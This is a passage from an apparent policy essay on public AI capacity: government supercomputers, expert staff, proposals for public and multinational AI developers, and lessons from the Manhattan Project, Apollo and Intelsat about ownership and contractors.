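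Public computing capacity gives a government somewhere to run these models. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Spread over five years, that is £45 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. Such a machine lets researchers test and adapt models without asking a cloud company, but it does not supply a leading model. It also shifts some of the dependence to Nvidia, and the chips will need replacing within a few years.

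Expert government staff are probably the best value. A team of 100 people at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, probably less than the yearly cost of running and replacing a large supercomputer. They could tell a minister when a cheaper model would do, when a company was exaggerating a threat, and whether a safeguard worked. The argument in June was about this kind of question. The Commerce Department's testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

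Governments struggle to keep AI experts because AI companies pay much more, so they may borrow experts from those companies instead. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos. Governments can learn quickly from engineers on loan, but those engineers cannot give them an independent view of their employer. Government experts also need early access to the models, so a legal right to test them would make those experts far more useful.

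### The case for a public developer

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argue that a government that relies on a few dominant companies risks high prices, less innovation and suppliers whose interests differ from the public's. They want the American government to own the whole system and build AI with its own staff on its own computers. Private developers would continue alongside it, under stricter regulation like that applied to utilities.

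A public developer of protective AI could take on work that has no paying customer, such as protecting old pump controllers or giving early warning of a new virus. It would also give the government a better alternative when bargaining with companies, and that could lower their prices even if the public developer's AI was never the best.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who moved from an American national laboratory to Microsoft, has criticised the proposal as impractical. He argues that government purchasing is too slow for a field in which companies build huge new machines every year, and that public salaries will not attract enough people who know how to run them. The government's existing supercomputers also come from private suppliers. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, but Lockwood has worked on both sides and his objections are serious.

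The objections to a public developer are strongest if it tries to match the leading companies. A smaller one could adapt open-weight models to hospital equipment or DNA screening, where knowing the user matters more than computing power. It would still need a reliable budget and some freedom from ordinary pay and purchasing rules. Political risk would also remain, because ministers could redirect a public developer or shut it down.

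Public ownership in one country does little for its allies. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international developer of the most advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits, and prohibit everyone else from doing the same work. Others could still develop narrower AI systems.

Members of such a body would at least have a vote when another government wanted to cut them off. But the plan depends on a worldwide ban, and its designers do not try to show that governments would agree to one. With only one developer, users would also lose the protection they now get from having a second supplier. If that developer's model had a weakness, every member's defences might share it. The country that hosted the computers could also still turn them off.

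A multinational developer without a monopoly would be more realistic for defensive work. Several governments could jointly pay for models that repair software or detect outbreaks, while leaving companies free to compete. This would not control dangerous AI, as the 2023 proposal is meant to, but it could give smaller countries a defence that no single government could withdraw.

### Three state projects and their contractors

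Proposals for public AI often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or Apollo, which put people on the Moon. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a less familiar precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that owned and ran communications satellites.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Intelsat |
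|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | US government | US government | Member countries, through shares |
| Secrecy | Extreme | Low, with launches on live television | Low |
| Contractors | Companies built and ran the main plants | Companies and universities did most of the work | Hughes built the first satellite |
| Purpose | Build a weapon | Land people on the Moon before 1970 | Sell international telephone and television links |

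All three relied on private companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee. But the government owned the plants, so it could change the operator. When DuPont wanted to leave in 1946, General Electric took over Hanford and production continued.

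Apollo shows how hard it can be to replace a contractor that has the skills. At the peak in the mid-1960s, contractors employed about nine-tenths of the roughly 400,000 people working for the American space agency, NASA. NASA kept enough engineers to check the contractors' work. In 1965 one of its teams found serious management problems at North American Aviation, which was building the crew spacecraft. NASA kept the company on, and in January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a test. NASA then demanded major changes but did not replace the company, because starting again would have taken years.

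Intelsat dealt with the different problem of how countries could share a system that one of them dominated. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the shares and votes. Under the original agreement, important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. The United States could therefore block an important decision but not make one alone. A later agreement capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

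Intelsat also averaged its prices across the world, so busy routes helped pay for quiet ones. That let it serve poor countries that a profit-seeking company might have ignored. But it had customers from the start, and MacAskill and Hadshar choose it as a model partly because they expect advanced AI to be mainly commercial. A virus alarm would instead need taxes or fixed contributions from members.

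The Manhattan Project's secrecy would suit only a small part of defensive work. It makes sense to keep the details of the cryptographic weaknesses secret until users have changed their systems. But secrecy would seriously hamper software repair, where thousands of maintainers and hospitals have to know what to install. Even extreme secrecy did not keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies. In a RAND study, Vermeer also doubts that anyone could own frontier AI the way the government owned the bomb's materials.

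Hanford's division between a public owner and a private operator is more useful. A government could own the test networks, the digital twins of hospital equipment and a fixed copy of the model, and hire a company to run them. If the company failed or withdrew, another could take over without rebuilding everything. The government would have to buy the ownership rights at the start and guard its copy of the model well, since a thief could use it for attacks. Like NASA, it would need engineers who could judge the contractor. It would also need a second company able to take over, which NASA lacked.
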